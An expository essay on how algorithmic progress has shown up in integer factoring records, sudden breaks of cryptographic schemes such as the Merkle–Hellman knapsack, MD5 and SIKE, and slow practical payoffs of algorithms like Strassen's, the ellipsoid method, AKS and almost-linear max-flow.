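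The product of 32 and 200 is a square because each prime appears in it an even number of times. The remainder 115 is useful only if another remainder is also divisible by 23. For a large n, a program collects millions or billions of remainders that have only small prime factors, then solves a huge system of equations to find a combination in which every prime appears an even number of times. Collecting the remainders is usually most of the work. Smaller remainders are much more likely to have only small prime factors, so better methods either find smaller remainders or test them with less computation.

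### Three ways to search

The continued-fraction method, from the 1970s, uses fractions very close to the square root of n. For 1,649, one such fraction is 81/2, and 81² is only 35 less than 4 × 1,649. These differences have at most about half as many digits as n. But the program has to divide each difference by one small prime after another, and nearly all the differences turn out to be useless.

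Carl Pomerance's quadratic sieve, from 1981, avoids most of those divisions. It takes numbers in order, as in the example above. Because 5 divides the remainder for 42, it also divides the remainders for 47, 52, 57 and every fifth number after that. The program can therefore step along the list, marking the remainders that each small prime divides, and then keep the entries with enough marks. The remainders grow as the list gets longer, so later versions regularly switch to a new list.

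They still have at least about half as many digits as n. The number field sieve, which mathematicians developed around 1990, gets below that by working in two number systems at once. For example, 1,649 in powers of 11 is

11³ + 2 × 11² + 6 × 11 + 10

The next step is to define a new number r for which r³ + 2r² + 6r + 10 equals zero. Putting 11 in place of r gives 1,649, which is divisible by n. Replacing r with 11 in any correct equation therefore leaves both sides with the same remainder on division by n. For each pair of whole numbers a and b, the program checks whether a − 11b and a³ + 2a²b + 6ab² + 10b³ both split into small primes. The second expression measures the size of a − br in the number system that includes r. Enough successful pairs give one square in the ordinary whole numbers and another in the system with r, and replacing r with 11 turns these into two whole-number squares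 with the same remainder.

For a very large n, the program succeeds more often than it would with the quadratic sieve, even though both quantities have to split into small primes, because each is so much smaller than the quadratic sieve's remainders. For a number as small as 1,649, the method takes more work than it saves.

### The cost formula

The standard estimate of how the work grows with n is

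cost ≈ exp(c (ln n)^a (ln ln n)^(1−a))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so ln n is proportional to the number of digits. If a were 1, the running time would be a power of n, as it is for trying every divisor. If a were 0, it would be a power of the number of digits, and RSA would be useless. The continued-fraction method and the quadratic sieve both have a = 1/2, but c is lower for the quadratic sieve, at about 1. The number field sieve has a = 1/3 and c ≈ 1.92.

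| Digits in n | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | quadratic sieve, by 3× |
| 155 | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | number field sieve, by 4× |
| 250 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 × 10²³ | number field sieve, by 270× |

The two running times are equal at about 125 digits. This crossover is approximate because the formula leaves out terms that shrink only slowly as n grows. In practice, the quadratic sieve is still faster below about 100 digits.

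Nobody had proved that the number field sieve is as fast as the formula implies. The best proven guarantee for any method dates from 1992 and has a = 1/2. In November 2026 Google published an AI system's proof that would lower a to 1/3 if correct, but outside mathematicians had not yet checked it, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026). In the new guarantee, c is at least 105. By the formula, it would improve on the old guarantee only for numbers with more than ten trillion digits.

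### 5.5 digits a year

Grace found that the largest number people could factor grew by about 5.5 digits a year, from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222. (RSA-768, the record when she wrote, actually has 232.) Progress looks steady on her graph, but she could not find a good measure of how much came from better algorithms, because the later factorizations also used far more computing.

*General Purpose Factoring Records*, a copy of the table Grace used, lists 275 MIPS-years of work for a 116-digit record in 1990. A MIPS-year is the work that a computer does in a year at a million instructions per second. Grace estimates, using a rough conversion between the units of different decades, that the figure had risen about ten-thousandfold by the time of her report. Since MIPS-years measure work rather than time, this increase includes the effect of faster processors. A doubling of speed every eighteen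 months for twenty years would account for all of it. Individual projects varied a great deal, however. For example, about 600 people contributed over the internet to the 129-digit record of 1994.

The running-time formula gives a rough estimate of how much better software reduced the work. With the quadratic sieve of 1990, going from 116 to 232 digits would have multiplied the work by about 240 million. The actual increase was about ten thousand, so better methods and programming would account for the remaining factor of roughly 24,000. In orders of magnitude, software and computing power would then have contributed about equally, which is at the upper end of Grace's general finding. The estimate is crude. From 116 to 120 digits, for instance, the formula predicts that the work roughly doubles, but in the table it triples.

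### Why the new sieve barely shows

The switch from the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve is hard to see in the factoring record. The quadratic sieve still held the record in April 1994, at 129 digits, several years after the number field sieve appeared. The record rose by three or four digits a year between 1990 and 1994, and by about six and a half a year from then until the end of 2009. That is a modest increase for a method that changed the exponent in the running-time formula.

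This is partly because, when the number field sieve took over, the largest numbers that could be factored were close to the crossover size, at which the two methods needed the same amount of computation. The new method therefore saved little at first. Its advantage grew with the size of the numbers, to about 4-fold at 155 digits and 120-fold at 232. The large improvement was spread over fifteen years, so no single record reflects all of it.

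People stop at the largest number they have the computing power to factor, and the computing needed rises so steeply with length that even a large saving adds few digits. According to the formula, the computing that factored a 232-digit number with the number field sieve would have factored a number of about 200 digits with the quadratic sieve. A 120-fold improvement therefore added 32 digits, or about six years of progress at Grace's rate. Anyone looking for jumps in a graph of digits would miss this improvement, but it would be clear in a graph of the computing needed to factor a 232-digit number.

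In July 2026, Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a version of the quadratic sieve for graphics chips, factored the 155-digit RSA-155. The number field sieve, a newer and better method, had factored the same number in August 1999. The 27-year gap gives some idea of how much hardware progress the better method was worth, though it probably exaggerates the difference, because few people had reason to try the quadratic sieve on numbers that large in the meantime.

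### RSA-240 and RSA-250

Two factorizations a few months apart show how much more computation extra digits require when the software and hardware stay almost the same. Both used the number field sieve program CADO-NFS, and the teams reported both computing times for the same 2.1 GHz processor. The 240-digit number took 900 core-years (years of work by one processor core), 800 for sieving and 100 for the equations, according to the announcement reproduced in *RSA-240 Factored* (Schneier, 2019). The 250-digit number took 2,700 core-years, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020).

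Ten more digits therefore tripled the computing required, whereas the formula gives a factor of 2.6. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on both factorizations, expected another tripling for 260 digits. At that rate, a tenfold improvement in software or hardware adds about 21 digits. Sustaining Grace's rate of 5.5 digits a year would require the product of available computing and software efficiency to grow by about 80 percent a year.

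These factorizations also provide some of the best recent evidence that software progress continued. In *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) report that their 240-digit computations took significantly less computing time than they had expected from earlier records. They credit variants of the algorithm and well-chosen parameters, not new machines. But the saving is relative to an extrapolation from older records. They used identical hardware and software to compare factoring with a related problem, the discrete logarithm, which turned out to be not much harder at the same size, but not to compare old software with new.

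### The records of September 2026

The record then stood for six and a half years. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 260-digit RSA-260. He used the same algorithm and a heavily optimised CADO-NFS, whose demanding parts were rewritten for graphics chips (GPUs) with the help of AI programming agents. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) puts the total at about 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000. Lu says he cut the practical cost of sieving about tenfold compared with the best publicly known methods.

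Later that month Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the factors of RSA-896, the current public record, which has 896 binary digits (270 decimal digits). According to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude helped him adapt CADO-NFS to run on GPUs. The computation ran for ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs and used about 30 GPU-years. Weis stressed that the algorithm had not become significantly faster.

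The record gained 20 digits in a month, after growing by only 1.8 digits a year from the end of 2009 to early 2020. At that rate, 20 digits would take about eleven years. Six and a half years had passed since early 2020, so the new record is only about five years ahead of trend, half of what AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. Software alone doesn't explain the gain, which came from adapting an old algorithm to a kind of chip that the earlier records had not used.

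Even with the two new records, growth since 2009 averages 2.3 digits a year, less than half of Grace's rate. Two likely reasons are slower hardware progress and weaker motivation, since the company ended its challenge and the prizes in 2007. Extending her trend from 2009 would have led a forecaster to expect a record of about 324 digits by now.

That would have been enough to break the 1,024-bit (309-digit) keys that RSA users once relied on. According to Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026), factoring one takes 500,000 to a million core-years, at least 185 times as much computation as RSA-250. The keys now in use have at least 2,048 bits, and Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking one would take roughly ten billion times as much work as RSA-260.

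We can't rule out from the public record that someone has a better method and is keeping it secret. In late November 2026, rumours that an AI laboratory had broken a 2,048-bit key alarmed many people, but no one produced evidence. *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the Anthropic paper some had expected to contain the attack was not about RSA.

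Some published improvements also have no effect on the record for the largest number factored. An attacker with many keys of the same length can share part of the work among them. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with academic researchers, found a way to cut the average work needed to factor each additional 1,024-bit key about thirtyfold. A thirtyfold saving on a single number of record size would make it possible to factor a number about 31 digits longer, but this saving applies only to batches of keys.

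## Sudden breaks of cryptographic schemes

Factoring methods have advanced against RSA a few digits at a time. Other schemes that seemed unbreakable became worthless within months, and in one case over a weekend. These sudden breaks are the hardest cases to reconcile with the view that software improves in small steps.

### Strength in bits

Cryptographers state the strength of a scheme in bits. A scheme has 128 bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, so each bit lost halves the attacker's work. A billion computers, each doing a billion operations a second, would need about ten trillion years to carry out such an attack.

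The number of operations an attack needs doesn't depend on the machine, so any reduction in that number for the best known attack is entirely algorithmic progress. A one-bit reduction halves the number of operations, which is equivalent to two years of hardware progress if computers double in speed every two years. Designers fix key sizes when they publish a scheme, so later attacks can be compared on the same problem. Records for SAT solvers and chess engines rarely have a machine-independent measure or a fixed problem.

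The weakness of bit security as a measure is that nobody can run an attack of 2¹²⁸ operations, so the computation it would take has to be estimated. Some people count machine instructions, others count multiplications of huge numbers, and many ignore memory. Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel (2014) call the notion of bit security "quite fuzzy" in a footnote to *Breaking '128-bit Secure' Supersingular Binary Curves*. A difference of five bits between two estimates may mean nothing, but the sudden breaks removed dozens of bits.

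### A knapsack with a hidden order

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key schemes, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the key's owner can decrypt it. It relies on the knapsack problem, which Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* defines as finding out whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. A list of 100 numbers has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, and the best general methods of the time still needed about 2⁵⁰ steps.

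Some lists are easy, however. In the list 2, 3, 6, 13, each number is larger than the sum of the earlier ones. To make 21, you must use 13, because the others add up to only 11. That leaves 8, so you must use 6, and then 2.

The owner starts with an easy list and disguises it by multiplying each number by 17 and keeping the remainder after division by 31. The resulting list, 3, 20, 9, 4, is the public key. To send the bits 1011, someone adds the first, third and fourth numbers in the key and sends the sum, 16. The owner multiplies 16 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and divides by 31 to get a remainder of 21. The owner then recovers the bits by finding which numbers in the easy list add up to 21.

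Shamir and Zippel (1978), in *On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme*, broke a simplified version of the scheme, but the full version seemed to resist their attack. Adi Shamir kept trying and found a way to break the full scheme on 20 April 1982, according to dhp (1982), in *Knapsack Code Broken*, a message on the discussion network Usenet. An attacker can use any multiplier and divisor that turn the public list back into an easy one, not just the owner's pair. Shamir reduced the search for such a pair to an integer program with only a few variables. For almost all keys, the time his attack takes grows only as a power of the length of the list, so longer keys give little protection.

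### MD5 collisions

MD5, from 1992, turns a message of any length into a 128-bit fingerprint. Software uses fingerprints to check that nobody has altered a file, so it should be infeasible to produce a collision, meaning two messages with the same fingerprint. RFC Editor's *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm*, the MD5 standard, conjectures that producing one is infeasible. Its summary, reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, estimates that it would take about 2⁶⁴ operations. No 128-bit fingerprint can do better, because among 2⁶⁴ random messages, two are fairly likely to share a fingerprint by chance.

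MD5 starts its calculation from a fixed internal state. In 1993 Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found a collision between runs that started from two different states, and in 1996 Hans Dobbertin found one in which both runs started from a state he chose. Neither was a collision in MD5 as people used it. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang's team from Shandong University announced collisions in standard MD5 and several other hash functions. They took two messages that differed in a few chosen bits, then adjusted the remaining bits so that the differences cancelled out by the end of the calculation.

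The attack on MD5 took about 2³⁹ operations, so after twelve years of public study MD5 had lost 25 bits of security, equivalent to fifty years of hardware progress. The break was partial, because finding a message that matches a given fingerprint still takes about 2¹²³ operations with the best known attack, compared with the intended 2¹²⁸.

### Discrete logarithms in 2013

Dividing 3⁴ by 17 leaves a remainder of 13, so 4 is the discrete logarithm of 13 to the base 3. When the divisor is hundreds of digits long, computing the remainder from the exponent takes almost no time, but nobody knows a fast way to recover the exponent from the remainder. Many systems for agreeing on a secret key depend on this difference.

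Some of them replaced whole numbers with polynomials whose coefficients are 0 or 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Such a system has characteristic 2, and systems of characteristic 3 work similarly. To find logarithms in these systems, a program looks for polynomials that split into simple factors, much as factoring programs look for numbers that split into small primes. In 1984 Don Coppersmith found a method with a = 1/3 in the running-time formula, the value the number field sieve later reached for factoring. Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel (2016), in *Indiscreet logarithms in finite fields of small characteristic*, write that progress then remained "essentially static for nearly thirty years".

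The program used to depend on luck for its polynomials to split. In early 2013 two groups independently found families of polynomials that split by construction, or do so very often. One useful type has degree q + 1 and splits about once in q³ attempts. For q = 64, that is once in 262,144, whereas a random polynomial of the same degree would split completely about once in 8 × 10⁹⁰. (Nobody had been foolish enough to try random polynomials of that degree, so the ratio isn't a speedup.)

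Antoine Joux, who led one of the two efforts, soon had a method with *a* = 1/4. By June, Barbulescu, Gaudry and colleagues had in effect reduced *a* to zero, with a running time of about n to the power log n for an n-bit problem (*A quasi-polynomial algorithm for discrete logarithm in finite fields of small characteristic*, 2013). Their analysis relied on unproven assumptions. Kleinjung and Wesolowski later proved that a running time of this kind is possible (*Discrete logarithms in quasi-polynomial time in finite fields of fixed characteristic*, 2019).

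The size of the largest solved problem rose from 923 bits in 2012 to 6,168 bits in May 2013, though the 6,168-bit problem had a special form that makes the calculation easier. The record for problems without such a form was 4,404 bits in January 2014. Earlier records had risen by an average of 28 bits a year since 1984, so the new one was about 120 years ahead of the trend, a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. The earlier records also fit an exponential trend of about 7 percent a year, which puts the new record only about twenty years ahead.

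Working out what this meant for actual schemes took longer. Designers had proposed two curves as 128-bit secure. After the breakthroughs, another team worked through the new methods and concluded that one curve still had very close to 128 bits of security and the other had at most 94.6. In 2014, Granger and colleagues cut the estimate for the first to about 59 bits and broke the second outright with 52,240 core-hours of computing, or about six years on one core. They didn't need the June algorithm for either result. The specialists' careful estimate for the first curve was therefore about 69 bits too high, even though they made it with knowledge of the new methods.

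### Rainbow and SIKE

In 2022, researchers broke two candidates in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contest to choose schemes that could withstand quantum computers. Cryptographers had been publicly trying to break the candidates for years.

Rainbow is a digital signature scheme from 2005. Forging a signature requires solving many quadratic equations in many variables. The key's owner can solve them easily because they have hidden layers that the owner can solve one after another. When Ward Beullens published his first attacks, Rainbow's designers replied that all three versions still met their security targets if one properly accounted for multiplication and memory. In February 2022, he found that a lucky guess reduces the search for the hidden layers to a much smaller set of equations. The smallest version was supposed to be as hard to break as a cipher with a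 128-bit key, but a laptop could now recover a key for it in 53 hours on average, or roughly 2⁵⁰ operations.

SIKE was built on SIDH, a method for agreeing on a secret key that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. SIDH uses elliptic curves, which are sets of solutions to equations such as y² = x³ + x, with a rule for adding two solutions to get a third. An isogeny is a map from one curve to another that preserves this addition. Each party chooses a secret isogeny from a public starting curve and publishes the curve where it ends. Each also publishes where the isogeny sends two particular points, because the other party needs this information to complete the exchange.

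In their conference slides *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru (2023) say the best earlier general attack takes about p^(1/4) steps, where p is the prime number that sets the size of the system. The smallest proposed version, SIKEp434, has a 434-bit prime, so that attack takes about 2¹⁰⁸ steps. SIKEp434 could still be proposed as a match for a 128-bit cipher because each step is itself a calculation and the attack also needs enormous memory.

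NIST advanced SIKE to its fourth round on 5 July 2022. Later that month, Castryck and Decru recovered a SIKEp434 key in 62 minutes on one core (*An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, 2022). Their attack uses a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. The attacker guesses the first part of the secret, glues two curves together into a two-dimensional object, and follows a long chain of maps. If the guess is right, the object splits into two curves again at the end of the chain, which almost never happens after a wrong guess.

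The secret in SIKEp434 has 137 digits in base 3, so there are about 2 × 10⁶⁵ possibilities. But an attacker who can check the digits a few at a time needs only a few hundred guesses.

### What a factor of 2⁸⁵ means

A core that does 2.4 billion operations a second completes about 2⁴³ of them in 62 minutes. Going from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁴³ is a factor of 2⁸⁵, which is 85 doublings, or 170 years of hardware progress at one doubling every two years. The same calculation for the larger versions of SIKE gives even longer periods:

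| Version | Claimed strength | Time on one core | Operations | Equivalent hardware progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 128 bits | 62 minutes | 2⁴³ | 170 years |
| SIKEp610 | 192 bits | 8 hours 15 minutes | 2⁴⁶ | 290 years |
| SIKEp751 | 256 bits | 20 hours 37 minutes | 2⁴⁷ | 420 years |

A single idea therefore counts as 170 or 420 years of progress, depending on the key. The old attack required computation that grew exponentially with the size of the prime, while the computation the new attack needs grows slowly. If the designer had chosen a key ten times as long, the same paper would have counted as thousands of years of progress.

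The conversion shows that no plausible growth in hardware would have broken SIKE, and that it took a new method. But the 2¹²⁸ figure was a judgment based on the fastest published attack, and a far faster one had been possible all along. Starting from the 2¹⁰⁸ steps of the general attack instead would reduce the 170 years to 130.

People have run both methods on one problem, a toy version with a 182-bit prime that Microsoft had offered a prize for breaking. In 2021, Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto broke it with the old kind of attack in a little under ten core-years. Castryck and Decru's program took about four minutes. That is a speedup of roughly a million, equivalent to forty years of hardware progress, but far less than 2⁸⁵.

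AI Impacts' measure doesn't work here, because the running time of the best general attack on SIDH had stayed at the fourth root of p since 2011, so there was no earlier rate of progress to divide by. The years of progress also mean very little outside this problem, since nothing else that computers do became 2⁸⁵ times faster. Even for SIKE, most of those years were more than the break required. A later version of the attack needed only ten minutes for SIKEp434, which is another five years of progress on this scale, but it made no practical difference because SIKE was already broken.

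### Why the breaks were abrupt

One explanation is that the broken schemes had structure that the general problem lacks. SIDH fits this explanation best. 小貫 (2022), in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, points out that the attack doesn't apply to the general problem of finding an isogeny between two curves, only to the version in which the attacker also sees the extra points. Shamir's attack likewise needed the hidden easy list. Lenstra's *Integer Programming and Cryptography* corrects a *Scientific American* report that Shamir had solved the knapsack problem itself. The advances of 2013 left discrete logarithms for ordinary large primes about as hard as before.

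But some attacks don't need hidden structure. *A Knapsack Type Public Key Cryptosystem* (1985) describes a later attack, by Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko, that works without any assumption about how the owner built the list. Structure also isn't enough to predict a break. RSA and the standard cipher AES have plenty of it, and people have looked hard for ways to exploit it without breaking either.

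Neglect is a weaker explanation for these breaks. MD5 was in use all over the internet for most of the twelve years before it was broken, and mathematicians had worked on discrete logarithms in small characteristic for nearly thirty years. However, the number of years is a poor measure of how much attention the right approach received. Kani's theorem was 25 years old, but it came from a part of geometry that few cryptographers read. Granger and colleagues say people hadn't realised that one way to get polynomials that split was even possible. A count of the researchers who had tried the right approach would settle the question, but nobody has one. When researchers did try these approaches, several made progress at about the same time. Two groups found the splitting polynomials in 2013, and Castryck and Decru learned just before posting their paper that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were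 pursuing related ideas.

A third explanation is that progress was gradual and only the failure was sudden. If the best attack on a scheme improves from 2¹⁰⁰ operations to 2⁹⁰, the scheme is still as safe in practice, but the next improvement may break it. Most of the breaks came after warnings. Researchers had found near-collisions in MD5, Beullens had published his first attacks on Rainbow, and others had used SIDH's extra points to attack careless users and versions with unbalanced parameters. Anyone who treated these results as progress would have been less surprised by the breaks. But the warnings amount to far less than 85 bits of progress, so this explanation can't fully account for the break of SIKE.

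The problem sizes people work with probably explain much of the rest. The number field sieve replaced older methods near the size where it first became faster, so its advantage appeared only gradually. Designers of encryption schemes, by contrast, choose sizes far beyond the reach of known attacks. If someone then finds an attack whose running time grows more slowly with size, its full advantage at that size appears immediately. This fits the SIKE timings, where the advantage was about 2²⁰ on the toy problem and far larger on the real one.

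### Schemes that eroded or held

These cases are famous because the schemes were broken, so they can't show how often schemes fail this way. AES became a US standard in 2001, and the best published attack on its full 128-bit version takes about 2¹²⁶ operations, a quarter of the work of trying every key. Robert McEliece's scheme based on error-correcting codes, which is as old as the knapsack scheme, also remains unbroken, though it needs larger keys than he first proposed.

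SHA-1, a hash function from 1995, is an intermediate case. Its designers intended finding a collision to take 2⁸⁰ operations. In 2005 Wang and her colleagues reduced that to 2⁶⁹, a loss of eleven bits of security in one step. Researchers produced the first actual collision twelve years later, after reducing the work by about six more bits. Unlike SIKE's supporters, browser makers and others had time to plan a replacement.

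Some reported breaks are mistakes. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, the family of problems that NIST's main new standards depend on. The algorithm didn't cover the standards' exact settings, but people were alarmed because an improved version might. Eight days later two readers independently found an error that Chen couldn't fix, and he withdrew the claim. SIKE's attackers, by contrast, had published a program, so people could test the attack without waiting for experts to check the proof. Sutherland (2022), *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, is a set of notes for a talk on the Monday after the attack paper appeared. Sutherland planned to solve Microsoft's $50,000 challenge in front of the audience in under five minutes.

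In 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents helped to find an attack on batches of 1,024-bit RSA keys. This looks like gradual erosion rather than a sudden break. The attack's thirtyfold saving is equivalent to about five bits of security, or ten years of hardware progress, and cryptographers had been telling people to abandon keys of that length for more than a decade.

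## Famous algorithms whose practical gains came slowly

Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE worked on real keys as soon as they implemented it. Most famous algorithms have taken far longer to make anything faster, and some never have.

A theorem about running time usually describes how the work grows with the size of the problem and leaves out constant factors. The method with the better theorem may therefore be faster only above a crossover size, as in factoring. A method that saves multiplications may also run slower if it moves more data, because a processor can multiply two numbers much faster than it can fetch them from main memory. It may lose accuracy too, and it has to beat an existing program that people may have been tuning for decades.

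### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. If you cut each matrix into four blocks, A₁₁ to A₂₂ and B₁₁ to B₂₂, the ordinary method multiplies eight pairs of blocks. In 1969 Volker Strassen found that seven products are enough:

- P₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)
- P₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂)B₁₁
- P₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂)
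- P₄ = A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁)
- P₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂
- P₆ = (A₂₁ − A₁₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂)
- P₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂)

Sums of these give the four blocks of the answer. For example, the top right block should be A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂, which equals P₃ + P₅ because the two A₁₁B₂₂ terms cancel.

One level of Strassen's method uses 18 additions of blocks, where the ordinary method uses four. Counting every addition and multiplication, the ordinary method takes 2n³ − n² operations and one level of Strassen's takes 1.75n³ + 2.75n². The two are equal at n = 15, so Strassen's method needs fewer operations from n = 16 upwards. But *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) lists earlier programs for ordinary processors and graphics chips that became faster only once the matrices reached a certain size, which ranged from 896 to 20,000 depending on the program. The paper attributes this to the extra reading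 and writing of intermediate results. According to *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with BLIS* (2016), the simplest version has to store 17 extra blocks, which more than doubles the memory it needs.

The crossover is much lower when arithmetic is slow compared with moving data. For numbers with more digits than a processor handles directly, *Acceleration of complex matrix multiplication using arbitrary precision floating-point arithmetic* (2023) applies Strassen's method until the blocks are smaller than 32, though this threshold is a setting in its program rather than a measured crossover.

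A program can use the same trick again on each of the seven products, and each level saves another eighth of the multiplications. Halving them takes about 5.2 levels, since (7/8)^5.2 ≈ ½. In practice that means six. Each level also halves the size of the blocks, and the last level must still work on blocks large enough for it to pay. If one level starts to pay at a size of 1,000, the requirements are:

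| Levels | Multiplications left | Smallest matrix on which every level pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 77% | 2,000 |
| 3 | 67% | 4,000 |
| 4 | 59% | 8,000 |
| 5 | 51% | 16,000 |
| 6 | 45% | 32,000 |

Halving the number of multiplications with Strassen's method takes a matrix with about a billion entries, 32 times larger in each direction than the smallest one on which the method helps at all. Programmers found an easier way to get a similar gain. *Strassen's Matrix Multiplication Algorithm for Matrices of Arbitrary Order* (2010) mentions that the ordinary method becomes twice as fast if the program works through the matrices in small tiles, so that the data pass through the processor's fastest memory only once. Tiling doesn't improve the theoretical result, because the number of multiplications stays at n³.

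Strassen's cancellations can also lose accuracy. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits, and the blocks are single numbers with A₁₁ = 1, A₁₂ = 0, B₁₂ = 1 and B₂₂ = 100,000. The top right entry should be 1. Strassen's method computes it as P₃ + P₅. P₃ is 1 − 100,000, which the machine rounds to −100,000, and P₅ is 100,000, so the sum is 0. The ordinary method gives the correct answer because it never subtracts the two large numbers.

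Strassen's method takes about n^2.81 operations when applied at every level of recursion. By 1990 mathematicians had lowered the exponent below 2.38, and AI systems have recently found new block schemes. The constant factors are far from equal, but if they were equal, going from 2.81 to 2.38 would reduce the number of operations by a factor of about 50 at n = 10,000. The 2010 paper describes the theoretically faster methods as impractical and identifies Shmuel Winograd's variant of Strassen's method as the one programmers implement.

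### Two challengers to the simplex method

By 1979, the simplex method for linear programming was over thirty years old, and mathematicians had built artificial problems on which it visits exponentially many corners. That year, Leonid Khachiyan published a proof that a different approach, the ellipsoid method, always finishes in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

The method starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, large enough to contain the solution, and tests the point at its centre. If the centre breaks one of the conditions, that condition rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the method draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half. This is quick with two variables, but with 1,000, each step shrinks the volume by only about 0.05 percent. Making the ellipsoid ten times narrower in every direction shrinks its volume by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which takes about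 4.6 million steps. Each step updates a table of a million numbers. The simplex method usually solves a problem of that size in thousands of steps.

Researchers around the world programmed the new method. In their experiments, it was almost always much slower than simplex, according to *Margaret Wright* (2014), a Simons Foundation profile of the optimisation researcher. It didn't overtake simplex on larger problems either, because the problems on which simplex is slow hardly ever arise in practice.

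Narendra Karmarkar announced his interior-point method in 1984 at AT&T Bell Labs. It had a similar guarantee and was also fast. The *New York Times* reported on its front page that it already seemed "many times faster than the simplex method" to early testers. AT&T declared the work proprietary, which made the claim hard for outsiders to check.

Some of the theory was already two decades old. Barrier methods, which also move through the interior of the allowed region, were common in the 1960s for problems with curved constraints. Wright (2005), in *The interior-point revolution in optimization*, describes their use for linear programming as unthinkable at the time because simplex was so dominant. They were almost forgotten in the 1970s. Researchers soon found that Karmarkar's method was closely related to barrier methods.

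Karmarkar's method did not replace simplex. By 2000 there were several high-quality interior-point programs (Wright 2000), but competition from them had also spurred the gains in simplex software that Bixby measured. Part of the value of Karmarkar's discovery was therefore faster simplex software. The simplex programs that testers compared with the new method in 1984 soon became obsolete. The NEOS Guide's *Interior-Point Methods* rates interior-point programs as competitive with the best simplex ones and often better, especially on large problems.

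### A proof that nobody needed for speed

In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena of the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur solved an old problem. They found a method that determines with certainty whether any number is prime, in a time that grows only as a power of its number of digits. Encryption software constantly needs large primes, so the method had a potential practical use.

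But the software already had a good test. If n is prime, dividing aⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1 for every whole number a from 1 to n − 1. For n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without finding a factor. A refined version from around 1980, the Miller–Rabin test, detects a composite number with a probability of at least 3/4 for a random choice of a. A composite number has less than one chance in 10²⁴ of passing the test for forty independent choices.

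The improved form of the 2002 method takes about b⁶ steps for a number with b binary digits, while one round of the randomised test takes about b² if the program multiplies large numbers efficiently. For 1,024 binary digits, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the 2002 method takes about 27 billion times as many steps as forty rounds of the randomised test. The gap widens for longer numbers, so the 2002 method does not overtake the randomised test at larger sizes. The theorem added certainty, but hardly any users needed more than the randomised test already gave them.

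### Maximum flow since 2022

Suppose a network of pipes with limited capacities connects a reservoir to a city. The maximum-flow problem is to find the most water that can get through. The classic approach, from 1955, finds a route with spare capacity, sends as much water as possible along it, and repeats. The Edmonds–Karp method of 1970 always takes the route with the fewest pipes, and needs at most about m³ steps for a connected network with m pipes. Programmers have had good practical methods for decades.

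In 2022 six researchers found a method whose running time is almost proportional to m. It also handles the harder version in which each pipe has a cost. The method repeatedly picks a loop in the network and reroutes flow around it, and an elaborate data structure finds each new loop without reading the whole network again. Any method has to read the network once, so the computer scientist Aleksander Mądry called the result "essentially the best possible" (Quanta Magazine, 2022). According to the magazine, the gains would appear only on networks far larger than real ones, though one of the six, Richard Peng, thought parts of the method might be in practical use within a year.

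The "almost" in "almost-linear" stands for a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of m, the number of pipes, but is enormous at any realistic size. Kavi (2024) calculated its effect in *Partial Implementation of Max Flow and Min Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis. With an unknown constant set to 1, the formula for the new method gives sixteen times as many steps as m³ for a network of ten billion pipes. This ratio rises further as networks grow before it starts to fall, and the two step counts are equal only when the number of pipes has about 13 million digits. If the constant is 2, the number of pipes must have 93 billion digits.

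These are upper limits on the work, though, and a program may do far less. So the calculation shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain on real networks, but it doesn't show that the idea is useless.

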